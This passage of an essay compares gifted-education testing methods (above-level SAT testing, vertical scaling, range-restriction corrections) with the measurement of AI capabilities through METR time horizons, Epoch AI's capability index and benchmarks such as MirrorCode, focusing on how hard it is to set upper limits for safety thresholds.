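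Running the same tasks more often would do little to narrow the interval. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a given task either all succeeded or all failed. This would happen about 60% of the time if attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on the task's length. After the first few attempts, METR would learn more from a new long task than from repeating the old ones.

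### A test that set no upper limit

METR tested a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, before its release in June 2026. It chose 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks did not provide one. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests (METR, 2026).

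Mythos 5 sometimes failed, including when it misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. But occasional failures like these don't show where a model's ability ends. To find that point, evaluators need tasks that the model usually fails, and they need to know that it fails because the work is too hard. METR wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. In November 2026, it released results from a suite with much longer tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

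METR nevertheless judged Mythos 5 "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for leading projects lasting several weeks, and added that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic. Part of its reasoning was that the results were consistent with a model roughly on the existing trend. This is weak support, because results that set no upper limit are also consistent with a model well above the trend. Anthropic also shared a little information that supported the on-trend reading, and on a separate open-ended research task the model made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. These observations make the conclusion plausible, but the 38 tasks could not have established it.

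### Asking for more than 50% reliability

One could reply that the suite has run out of hard tasks only under a rather undemanding definition of success. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes an analyst who considers the suite mostly saturated for measuring 50% horizons. But at 80% reliability, the analyst puts the best public models of the time at a little over an hour. The suite has many tasks of about that length and many longer ones, so the ceiling is much further away.

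The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of the 50% horizon. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, which has only two adjustable values, so a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, as METR pointed out in January 2026. When the analyst gave Opus 4.6 a perfect record on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Fitting other reasonable curves also raises recent models' 80% horizons, by as much as 100%.

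The right level of reliability depends on the threat. If a developer wants to know whether a model could replace its researchers, 80% or more may be appropriate, since people would have to find and fix the failures. An attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise success may need only 10%. On the fitted curve for Opus 4.6, the 10% horizon is about 480 hours, or 16 times the length of the longest task. That estimate is not trustworthy, but it shows that the suite runs out of hard tasks much sooner when occasional success is enough to do harm.

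Very high reliability is also hard to measure, but because it requires so many tasks. The same curve would give Opus 4.6 a 95% horizon of about five minutes, but Kwa and colleagues say their dataset is too small to measure horizons at that level with confidence. For a 99% horizon, METR estimates it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than the entire suite contains. Simple arithmetic gives a similar number, since a model that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row.

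Those tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them were broken or wrongly graded, a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model it tested.

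## Above-level testing: giving a harder test

Children who get nearly everything right on their own grade's test can take one written for older students. Psychologists call this above-level testing. Leta Hollingworth used it with Child E about a century ago. Large searches for exceptional children began to rely on it in the 1970s, when Julian Stanley started giving the SAT, the American college admissions test, to children aged about 12 and 13.

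### From one boy to thousands of children

In 1968 a computing instructor at Johns Hopkins University introduced Stanley to Joseph Bates, a 12-year-old who had outpaced the adults in a summer course. Stanley gave him several tests meant for university applicants, including the SAT. Bates did well enough for Hopkins to enrol him at 13. A test for 12-year-olds could not have supported that decision, because it would have shown only that he was far ahead of other 12-year-olds.

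Stanley's first talent search followed in 1972, using the mathematics part of the SAT. *Sex Differences in Mathematical Ability* (Benbow and Stanley, 1980) gives the results of the first six searches. The January 1979 search included 3,674 children, most of them in seventh grade and all from about the top 3% on a routine school test. A school report would have given nearly all of them a percentile of 97, 98 or 99.

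The children's scores spread out on the SAT. Combining the figures for boys and girls gives an average of about 422 and a standard deviation of about 84, on a scale from 200 to 800. About 2% of the children scored above 600, and the highest score was 790. College-bound students about five years older averaged about 467 that year.

Most of this spread probably reflected real differences between the children, whom the school test had hardly distinguished. The SAT's standard error is about 30 points for the students it was written for. If it was similar for these children, error accounted for about 900 of a total variance of about 7,100, which makes the reliability about 0.87.

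The SAT also has a ceiling. In the 1973 search, at least two boys scored the maximum of 800. The one-in-10,000 group in Stanley's study had scored at least 700 in mathematics or 630 on the verbal part before turning 13, so the test had little room left to distinguish among them.

### What the harder test gains and loses

The logistic model used earlier shows why this works. Suppose a tester replaces the 100 items of difficulty 0 with 100 items of difficulty 4:

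| Ability | Standard error, items of difficulty 0 | Standard error, items of difficulty 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.31 |

The harder test is more than six times as precise for an examinee at ability 6. It is nearly useless for an examinee at ability 0, who would get about two items right, or more by guessing if the items were multiple-choice. This problem is called a floor effect, and it is the main reason talent searches did not give the SAT to every 12-year-old.

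Above-level scores also help educators find the level of challenge a student needs, according to *Above-Level Testing in K-12 Schools* (2025), an article on what schools can learn from about 50 years of talent searches. A score at the 99th percentile for seventh grade gives a teacher little guidance on what to teach next, but a score above the average for college-bound 17-year-olds suggests that another year of seventh-grade arithmetic would be a waste.

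### Is it the same test at 12 as at 17?

This assumes that the items work the same way for children as for older students, which may not be true. Most 12-year-olds have not studied much algebra, so they may have to reason through a problem that a 17-year-old solves by a method learned in class. Stanley and Camilla Benbow thought this made the SAT a better test of mathematical reasoning for the younger group. But if they were right, a child and a 17-year-old with the same score may have reached it in different ways.

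This doubt dates back to at least 1996, when the collection *Intellectual Talent* (Benbow and Lubinski, 1996) included a chapter on item bias when seventh- and eighth-graders take the SAT's mathematics test. Warne, Doty and colleagues (2016), in *Above-Level Test Item Functioning Across Examinee Age Groups*, still found little research on the question, although professional standards require testers to gather evidence of validity before using a test on a new population.

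Warne and colleagues ran two studies comparing gifted middle-school students with the older examinees for whom the tests were designed. In the first, on the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills, item difficulties for the two groups were highly correlated. The second used SAT mathematics items to compare gifted middle-school students with high-school students who had similar scores on a separate intelligence test. The high-school students finished the items faster and knew more of the content. Overall, the items worked in much the same way at both ages, but Warne and colleagues warn that some can work differently depending on what a particular school has taught.

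This suggests that the items fall in a similar order of difficulty for both groups, but it is weaker evidence that their scores are comparable. If lack of teaching made every item harder for the younger students by the same amount, the two sets of difficulties would still correlate perfectly, yet a child would score lower than an older student of equal ability. That error is tolerable in a talent search, which compares children mainly with each other. It would matter more for a claim that a particular 12-year-old reasons as well as the average 17-year-old.

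For AI models, familiarity with a task is usually a bigger worry than unfamiliarity. A model may have seen the task or its solution in its training data, which makes the task easier for the model than for an equally able human, so success overstates the model's ability.

### METR's longer tasks

METR's nearest equivalent to a test for older students is a set of tasks that take human experts longer. The tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, and even the expanded suite it used for most of 2026 stopped at about 30 hours. On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a harder suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report's full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

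The new suite has more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

We can also use the doubling time to estimate how long a harder suite will stay hard enough. At that pace, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. If METR made its longest tasks four times longer, models would catch up in about seven months.

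Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The old suite had the same weakness, and Cotra pointed out that its longest tasks were the most likely to have estimated times. If the new estimates, like the old ones, are usually within a factor of four of the right answer, the error in a single task's length can equal seven months of AI progress in either direction.

Errors on individual tasks partly cancel, but errors that affect every task do not. In a reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler shifted all the human times by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's. This moved every model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change their growth rate. However, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would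 look too short compared with the easy ones, and progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this. Even a well-measured trend would not settle a rule-out, because a rule-out depends on the level of the horizon.

METR also tried to make its test harder without just making it longer. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, Newsroom America reports, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models still improved on the first task. METR placed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model of a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". There are only a few such tasks, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve on them. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that work of this kind is "much harder to study, and especially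 to quantify".

These results make it risky to read a week-long time horizon as a week of any expert's work. OpenAI has found that its models do worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the kind of task in METR's original suite. Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to calculate how long a real task can be for a model to succeed 80% of the time. Faisal reports Naam's results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives about 11 hours and five hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

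A developer worried about a model replacing its research staff can take some comfort from this gap, since research requires much judgment. But the success of a cyberattack can often be checked automatically, because the attacker either gets into the system or doesn't, so performance on checkable tasks may be the better guide there.

### Borrowing finished programs

Stanley could use a harder test that the College Board already had. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR and launched in June 2026, comes closest to doing the same for AI. It uses 25 existing programs, including a cryptography tool and a bioinformatics toolkit. The model has to rewrite each one from scratch, without seeing the original code or using the internet, and its version must produce exactly the same output on a set of tests. Some of the tests are hidden from the model so that it cannot just store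 the answers.

Human programmers have already spent months on the hard part, and the original program serves as the answer key, so nobody has to pay an expert to invent a month-long task and work out how to mark it.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The work took 14 hours and cost $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only one on a rarely used command for editing dates. That is strictly a failure, though Epoch AI reasonably treats it as near-perfect. Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at launch, solving 56% of it, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, so the benchmark was about the right difficulty for the best public models of the time.

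The benchmark lacks norms. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need between two and 17 weeks to rebuild gotree, but it did not have anyone do it. The top of that range is 8.5 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 11 months of progress at METR's latest doubling time.

Memorisation also complicates the results, because the programs are open source and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI looked for signs of this and found that models rebuilt several programs they did not seem to have memorised, and failed to rebuild others that they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, though it may explain some.

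Failure on MirrorCode means more than failure on most benchmarks, because Epoch AI knows that the tasks are possible and gives models the resources for a serious attempt. Many coding benchmarks stop a model after $1 to $10 of computing. An attempt at one of the largest MirrorCode tasks ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's current leaderboard limits each attempt to seven days, so a model that would have finished on the tenth day fails. The limit is understandable, because the leaderboard requires three attempts at each of 30 tasks. That would cost about $23,000 per model if every attempt cost as little as the gotree task, and $234,000 if every attempt cost $2,600.

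Failing every large MirrorCode task would show only that a model is limited at rebuilding programs whose behaviour is fixed in advance. The model might still be good at finding security flaws, which requires writing much less code and paying more attention to how a program could be misused.

### Problems that nobody has solved

An evaluator can go further and use problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI does this in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of research problems in mathematics that its staff discuss in the podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed*. A model cannot have memorised the solutions, because none exist yet, and unsolved problems will not run out soon.

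A correct solution to an open problem is strong evidence of ability, although it can be hard to say how strong. The problem may have stayed open for decades because it defeated everyone who tried it, or because hardly anyone tried. Each problem can also be used only once, since its published solution may end up in the training data of later models. Evaluators can compare several models fairly by giving them all a new batch of problems at the same time, but they can't use that batch to compare those models fairly with next year's.

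A model's failure on an open problem is close to uninformative, because every mathematician who has attempted the problem has also failed, and a model well above human level might fail too. A 12-year-old's miss on an SAT item is more informative, because many 17-year-olds can answer it. Open problems can show that a model has reached a very high level of ability, but they are a poor way to rule it out.

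The same is true of searching real software for unknown flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, which could have been because the model was limited or because curl had few flaws to find. To tell which, an evaluator needs programs with known flaws, which brings back the problem of writing test items that are hard enough.

### The cost of staying ahead

Suppose METR wanted 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people completing every task to measure how long humans take. That would require 50 × 32 × 2 = 3,200 hours of specialist work, more than a year and a half for one full-time expert, and would probably cost over a million dollars. These estimates exclude designing the tasks and the attempts that people abandon.

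If time horizons grow tenfold in a year, the equivalent tasks a year later will be 320 hours long, and measuring human times on them the same way will take 32,000 hours. Each person would work for eight weeks, during which the horizons of the best models would grow by about 40%. A suite built this way can be out of date before anyone uses it, which is a good reason to estimate human times instead and accept the resulting errors.

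The obvious way to cut the cost is to have AI write the tests. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, which is evidence against this approach for now, but a model that is borderline in November 2026 may be able to write useful ones fairly soon.

It is also unclear whether longer tasks are harder. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because people could divide them up and each need only an hour's worth of skill. Cotra suspects that many projects lasting months are similarly collections of tasks that take a few weeks each, plus some planning. If so, a model that can reliably do two weeks of work might manage much longer projects by splitting them among copies of itself, and the difference between a two-week and a six-month task would reflect less of a difference in ability than it appears to. Gotree's 40 commands may be an example,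 since a programmer can write many of them separately. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring how long a large team would need instead, which would count easily divided work as shorter.

The SAT did not have this difficulty. It was harder for 12-year-olds because of the content of its questions, and its publisher knew how hard those questions were because about a million older students took the test every year. Stanley's team got the questions, the marking and the comparison group for little more than the entry fee.

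For AI tasks that human experts can do, experts can fill the role that older students fill in talent searches, though testing them is expensive. For harder tasks, evaluators have no more able group to try the items on, except the models of a year or two from now. Until those models arrive, evaluators can't tell from the failures whether a task that every current model and every human fails is just beyond today's best model or far out of reach.

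## Putting easy and hard tests on one scale

Suppose one ten-year-old gets 45 items right on a fourth-grade mathematics test and another gets 30 right on an eighth-grade test. The scores alone don't show which child is better at mathematics. The same problem arises when an older AI model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 40% on a hard benchmark. To compare the children or the models, we need to know how much harder the second test is.

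### How schools join grade-level tests

Psychologists use vertical scaling to put tests written for successive grades on one scale. Publishers often include some of the same items in the tests for neighboring grades. Suppose a publisher fits the logistic model to each grade separately and sets the average pupil's ability to zero each time. Ten shared items have an average difficulty of 0.8 among fourth-graders and 0.2 among fifth-graders. Since the items are identical, the average fifth-grader must be 0.6 units more able than the average fourth-grader. Adding 0.6 to every fifth-grade ability and difficulty puts them on the fourth-grade scale.

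The growth a publisher reports depends on which items the tests share. If five of the ten shared items are about fractions, which the school teaches in fifth grade, those five might become easier by 1.0 while the five on older material become easier by only 0.2. A publisher who shared only the fractions items would report five times as much growth as one who shared only the items on older material.

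Publishers can instead give both tests to the same children. Talent searches already do this, since every child who takes the SAT through one has already taken a school test. But the school test hardly distinguished those children from one another, so their scores are little help in lining up the two scales. Linking the scales well requires children who find neither test far too easy or far too hard.

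Errors add up along a chain of tests. Joining the fourth-grade test to the eighth-grade one takes four links. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.1, the standard error of the chain is 0.2. If all four are off by 0.1 in the same direction, the total error is 0.4, or two-thirds of a year's growth in the example. When a school compares a gifted ten-year-old who took the eighth-grade test with classmates who took the fourth-grade one, the comparison includes all of this error.

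### AI models as the link between benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* joins AI benchmarks in a similar way, with AI models as the shared examinees. It applies the logistic model described earlier, treating each benchmark much like a single test item. The AI model's capability replaces the examinee's ability, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and its own slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination. Epoch AI estimates all of these together from every score it has, so nobody has to rate the benchmarks' difficulty by hand. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

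A small example shows how the links work. Four models have taken three benchmarks, none of them has taken all three, and every slope is 1:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | – | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | – | 2 |
| C | – | 73% | 27% | 4 |
| D | – | – | 73% | 6 |

If the difficulty of Easy is set at 0, then A, which scores 50% on it, is also at 0, and B, which scores 88%, is at 2. B scores 27% on Medium, which is what the curve gives for a benchmark one unit above the model, so Medium is at 3. By the same reasoning, C is at 4, Hard is at 5 and D is at 6. A and D have no benchmark in common, but the chain through B and C shows that they are 6 units apart.

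Suppose B's developer had trained it on questions like those in Easy, and B scored 95% instead of 88%. B's estimate would rise to 2.9. Medium would then look harder, because a model that seems stronger got 27% on it. The error would pass through C and Hard to D, raising D's estimate by almost a full unit, to 6.9, because an older model's score was inflated on a test that D never took. The same seven points would matter less in the middle of the range, where a rise from 50% to 57% would change B's estimate by only 0.3.

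A wrong slope also distorts the top of the scale. If the true slope of Hard is 2, the same scores put D at 5 instead of 6, which is one unit above C instead of two. C and D share no other benchmark, so the table doesn't show which slope is right. Giving D the Medium test would help, since a model at 6 should score about 95% on it and a model at 5 about 88%.

Epoch AI guards against such errors by requiring at least four benchmark scores for each model, so no comparison depends on a single chain like the one above. It also runs some benchmarks itself, because developers may publish only their most flattering results. It still warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that those who release their models' weights may do so more aggressively.

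These defences are probably weakest for the newest models. They get close to full marks on most old benchmarks, so their position relative to older models depends mainly on the few benchmarks where both old and new models get middling scores. Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new uncertainty estimates as better justified. Even good intervals of this kind are unreliable if the curve used to calculate them is wrong.

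### Human time as a common scale

METR measures each task's difficulty by how long people need to do it, so it does not need a chain of models. It can place a two-minute task and a 20-hour task on the scale before any model attempts them. But it has to assume that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks, using results from 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures, then fitted a spline, a flexible curve, relating that difficulty to human time. The curve is close to METR's straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than shorter ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours,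 although METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains.

A flexible curve can fit quirks in the data, so Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid about a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Their two statistical models did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For the strongest AI models, the methods gave nearly the same results, so the flat stretch changes estimates of past AI progress more than estimates for recent models.

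Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with the abilities in their statistical model, before converting them into minutes. After they matched the two scales, the abilities accounted for 99.6% of the variation in METR's horizons, measured in doublings. METR's chart therefore shows accurately how models compare on these tasks, even if the labels in minutes are sometimes misleading.

The straight line may not continue past 30 hours, where METR's old suite ended. The harder suite that Kinniment and colleagues used extends beyond that point. Another flat stretch is plausible if, as Cotra suspects, many projects lasting months are collections of shorter tasks. If month-long tasks were hardly more difficult than week-long ones, a small improvement could raise a model's horizon fourfold. Where difficulty rises steeply with task length, a large improvement could raise the horizon so little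 that progress appears to have stalled.

Tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR fails to model this variation and so overstates 80% horizons about tenfold. That estimate seems too high, because METR fits its curve to results on both easy and hard tasks, so the variation already affects the curve's slope. The other reasonable curves that METR tried also mostly raised recent models' 80% horizons. Moss thinks the correction would shift forecasts by no more than about a year, because it lowers the whole trend without changing how fast it rises.

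The human times are uncertain. When ErnestScribbler included that uncertainty in the horizon estimates, the intervals for individual models widened by only 14%. An error shared by every task is a more serious risk because, as described earlier, it could move all horizons by a factor of 2.3.

If a developer's capability threshold were a time horizon of 40 hours and a model measured exactly 40, an error by a factor of 2.3 could put the true figure at 17 hours or 92. At METR's latest doubling time, horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months.

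### Is a big jump on the scale a big jump in ability?

Even a perfectly linked scale has no natural unit. In the example with three benchmarks, the four models are evenly spaced at 0, 2, 4 and 6. An evaluator could replace every capability and difficulty x with e^(x/2) and rewrite the curve to match. The models would then be at 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and D would appear far ahead of the others. Both versions predict the same test scores, so these tests can't show which spacing is right.

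Schools have faced this problem for decades. Depending on the scaling method, the gap between strong and weak pupils can appear to widen or narrow as they grow up. So a vertical scale alone can't show whether gifted children are getting further ahead of their classmates.

Hours are a real unit, but measuring time horizons in hours doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because an extra hour of task length need not always represent the same gain in ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. That increase was larger in hours than all earlier AI progress, but in doublings it was about a fifth as large as the increase from GPT-4, which had a horizon of four minutes, to Opus 4.5. Few people would say that one minor release achieved more than everything before it, so doublings are probably the more sensible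 unit, though using them is still a choice.

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. When it launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady gains on the index can appear as exponential growth when measured in hours. The index's linearity depends on using a logistic curve for every benchmark. Another curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently.

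The choice of benchmarks can also make progress appear to speed up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have trained their models heavily. It found none on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, though there was too little early data to be confident that progress had stayed steady. The acceleration in programming and mathematics may well be real, but a general index will rise faster than general ability if new benchmarks mostly cover the skills that developers train hardest.

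A developer can often avoid choosing units, because any change of scale that preserves order keeps D above C and keeps a threshold between them where it was relative to both. For example, if a policy requires stronger safeguards once a model completes half of a given set of week-long tasks, the same models will require them whether the results are plotted in hours or doublings.

Measuring a model's lead in months, as Epoch AI did for Mythos Preview, helps too, because the date when other models reached a given score is the same on every scale. For a model ahead of all the others, however, that date is in the future. Estimating it means extending a trend, and whether that trend is straight or curved depends on the scale. Safety margins have a similar weakness, since "three points below the threshold" may be a large gap in ability on one part of the scale and a small one on another.

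Tying a safeguard threshold to results on particular hard tasks keeps errors in the lower links out of the decision. Suppose a developer instead sets the threshold at 6.5 on the example scale. D's score rises from 6 to 6.9 and crosses the threshold only because B trained for Easy. If the developer requires safeguards at 75% on Hard, D's 73% is below the threshold whatever B did.

All this assumes that the models can be ranked in a single order. Under METR's usual method that may not be possible, because each model has its own slope, so one model can lead another at 50% reliability and trail it at 80%. If all models share a slope, their curves never cross and the order is the same at every reliability level. When METR tested different curves by predicting results on task families it had left out of the fit, the shared-slope version did best. This is decent evidence for a single order on METR's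 software tasks, but it doesn't cover other kinds of work.

### When one number hides a talent

The models' ranking does change across different kinds of work. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166 on Epoch AI's index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. Astra scores 170 in mathematics, which means it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general score of 170.

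An unusual strength can also distort a scale meant to measure something broader. When METR recalculated its horizons without the 34 publicly available tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of the fall came from a handful of machine-learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 was far better than Opus 4.5. On one of them, Opus 4.6 always succeeded and Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also strong at this kind of optimisation work elsewhere. The strength therefore seems to be real, but the suite has so few long tasks that this one strength accounted for much of the model's apparent lead.

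More often, an average understates a narrow talent. Suppose a girl scores 145 on the nonverbal part of an ability test, higher than all but about one child in 700, and 100 on the verbal and quantitative parts. If each pair of parts has a correlation of 0.6, her overall score is about 117, near the 88th percentile. A school that looked only at the overall score would miss her, but she would qualify under South Carolina's aptitude rule, which accepts the 93rd percentile in a single area.

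An AI model with one exceptional skill can look ordinary in the same way. If a model scored 20 points higher than its competitors at hacking and the same as them in nine other areas, its simple average across all ten would be two points higher, the same as Astra's lead over Fable 5.1. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low general scores even if they are very capable in their own field. It publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and hacking, and the hacking score uses many benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

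To avoid noisy estimates, Epoch AI gives a model a domain score only if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the domain. A model that scored above 95% on all of them would get no domain score, although a dangerous-capability evaluator would most want to know about such a model.

Statistical analysis can show how many separate abilities a set of tests measures. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave 192 language models more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. They found that three underlying dimensions accounted for 77% of the variation between models, and interpreted these as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. Two of the benchmarks gave higher scores for refusing harmful requests, and a third gave higher scores for answering harmless requests that looked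 suspicious. Models that did well on the first two tended to do badly on the third, so averaging all three scores would partly cancel out these differences.

The method carries over to dangerous capabilities, but the three dimensions don't, because these benchmarks measure how models behave, not what they can do. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the American research institute Ai2, applies a related approach to individual questions to find out which abilities a benchmark really measures.

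ADeLe, a method published in *Nature* in 2026, builds a profile of a model's abilities from the demands of each task. It rates tasks on 18 scales, including reasoning and specialist knowledge, and defines a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. If a task needs high levels of two skills and a model has only one, the profile predicts failure, while an average of the two might predict success. This suits dangerous-capability evaluation, where the question is often whether a model has the particular skill that a would-be attacker lacks.

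A profile doesn't require a long test. Rivera and colleagues recovered their three dimensions quite accurately from 75 well-chosen questions. But this way of shortening a test tends to discard questions that every current model fails, because they don't distinguish between those models. Such a question may be the one that would reveal an exceptional model next year. Rivera and colleagues say that future models will require new calibration. An evaluator looking for rare ability should also keep some questions that no current model can answer.

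Measuring more skills also makes it more likely that one score will look like a talent by chance. Suppose a child has a true score of 100 in each of ten areas, and each test has the standard error of 4.7 points used earlier. Her best score will average about 107 through luck alone. A peak of seven points in a ten-part profile is therefore weak evidence of a special ability, and a school or an AI evaluator should test that skill again with new items. A peak of 45 points, like the girl's nonverbal score, is far too large to be due to chance.

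## Range restriction and the limits of proxy tests

Developers use proxy tests in place of real weapon-making. A proxy test measures something easier, such as the ability to answer questions about viruses, and the developer infers the ability of interest from the result. Schools also use proxies when they decide from an ability test which ten-year-olds will cope with harder work. The usual evidence for a proxy is a correlation between its scores and success at the real task. The apparent strength of that correlation depends heavily on who is in the group studied.

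### Why correlations shrink in a selected group

Suppose an ability test has a correlation of 0.70 with later performance in mathematics among all children. The test then accounts for 0.70², or 49%, of the variance in performance. The other 51% comes from everything else, such as teaching and effort. In a selected group whose test scores have only a third of the standard deviation, the variance that the test accounts for falls to a ninth, from 49% to 5.4% of the original total, while the other 51% stays the same. The correlation in this group is √(5.4 / 56.4), or 0.31, although an extra point on the test still predicts the same gain in mathematics.

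Psychologists often have results only for the selected group and need to work backwards. They usually use a correction that Robert Thorndike brought into common use in the 1940s, which R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* lists as "Thorndike Case 2":

R = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation in the selected group, R is the correlation in the full group, and u is the full group's standard deviation on the test divided by the selected group's. If r is 0.30 and u is 2, R is about 0.53.

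The formula takes a line fitted to a narrow band of scores and extends it to everyone. This works if the relationship is linear, outcomes scatter equally around the line at every score, and selection depended only on the test. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) warns that selection can make departures from the first two assumptions more serious.

The assumptions behind the correction for range restriction fail when a test has a ceiling. In the gifted programme used earlier to explain Tobit regression, the children's abilities have an average of 130 and a standard deviation of 10, but the test records nothing above 130. Suppose ability has a correlation of 0.50 with later grades among all children. The recorded scores in the programme have a standard deviation of only 5.8, so the children look more alike than they are. The fitted line is also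 too steep, because children with abilities above 130 are recorded as 130 and pull up the average grade at that score. The correlation within the programme is 0.31, and the formula raises it to 0.64 instead of 0.50.

Reliability also falls in narrow groups, as an earlier example showed. If the error variance stays the same, then:

1 − restricted reliability = (1 − full reliability) × u²

If a test has a reliability of 0.95 in the full population, error makes up 5% of the variance in scores. In a group whose standard deviation is a third as large, the total variance is a ninth as large, so the same amount of error makes up 45% of it and the reliability falls to 0.55. *Indirect Selection* uses this relationship in reverse to estimate u, the ratio of the two standard deviations, from the two reliabilities. The relationship holds when the school chose the children by other means, such as their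 grades. If the school used the same test, lucky errors helped some children get in, and the errors in the group no longer have their usual spread.

Truong and Koyejo's example benchmark has a reliability of 0.90 when scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. Among a few leading models whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, reliability would fall to about 0.38, and chance would account for most of the differences between their scores.

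### Does ability still matter within the top 1%?

Some psychologists have argued that a scientist needs a certain level of ability, but that beyond this threshold, success depends on other things. Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, trace this view back to at least 1962. They also quote a 2005 letter to *Science* in which 79 academics saw little evidence that the very highest scorers on standardised tests go on to better scientific careers, explaining that "too many other factors are involved".

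Range restriction could make this view look right even if it were wrong. On a bell curve, the standard deviation within the top 1% is about 0.31 of the standard deviation for everyone. If ability correlated 0.50 with success in the whole population, we would expect a correlation of only 0.18 within the top 1%, and a study of 100 gifted people would fail to detect it more often than not. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, say a fair test needs a high ceiling, a large sample, outcomes rare enough to distinguish exceptional people, and a long follow-up.

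Julian Stanley's talent searches met these conditions. Doctorates by age 33 rose with the standard the children had met at about 12 or 13:

| Ability at selection | People followed up | Average SAT mathematics score, men / women | Doctorate, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1,383 | 537 / 505 | 26% / 21% |
| Top 1 in 200 | 592 | 567 / 519 | 31% / 32% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 293 | 729 / 732 | 50% / 60% |

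Only 1–2% of Americans earn a doctorate, which here includes law and medical degrees. The last row covers only those who qualified in mathematics, 24 of whom were women.

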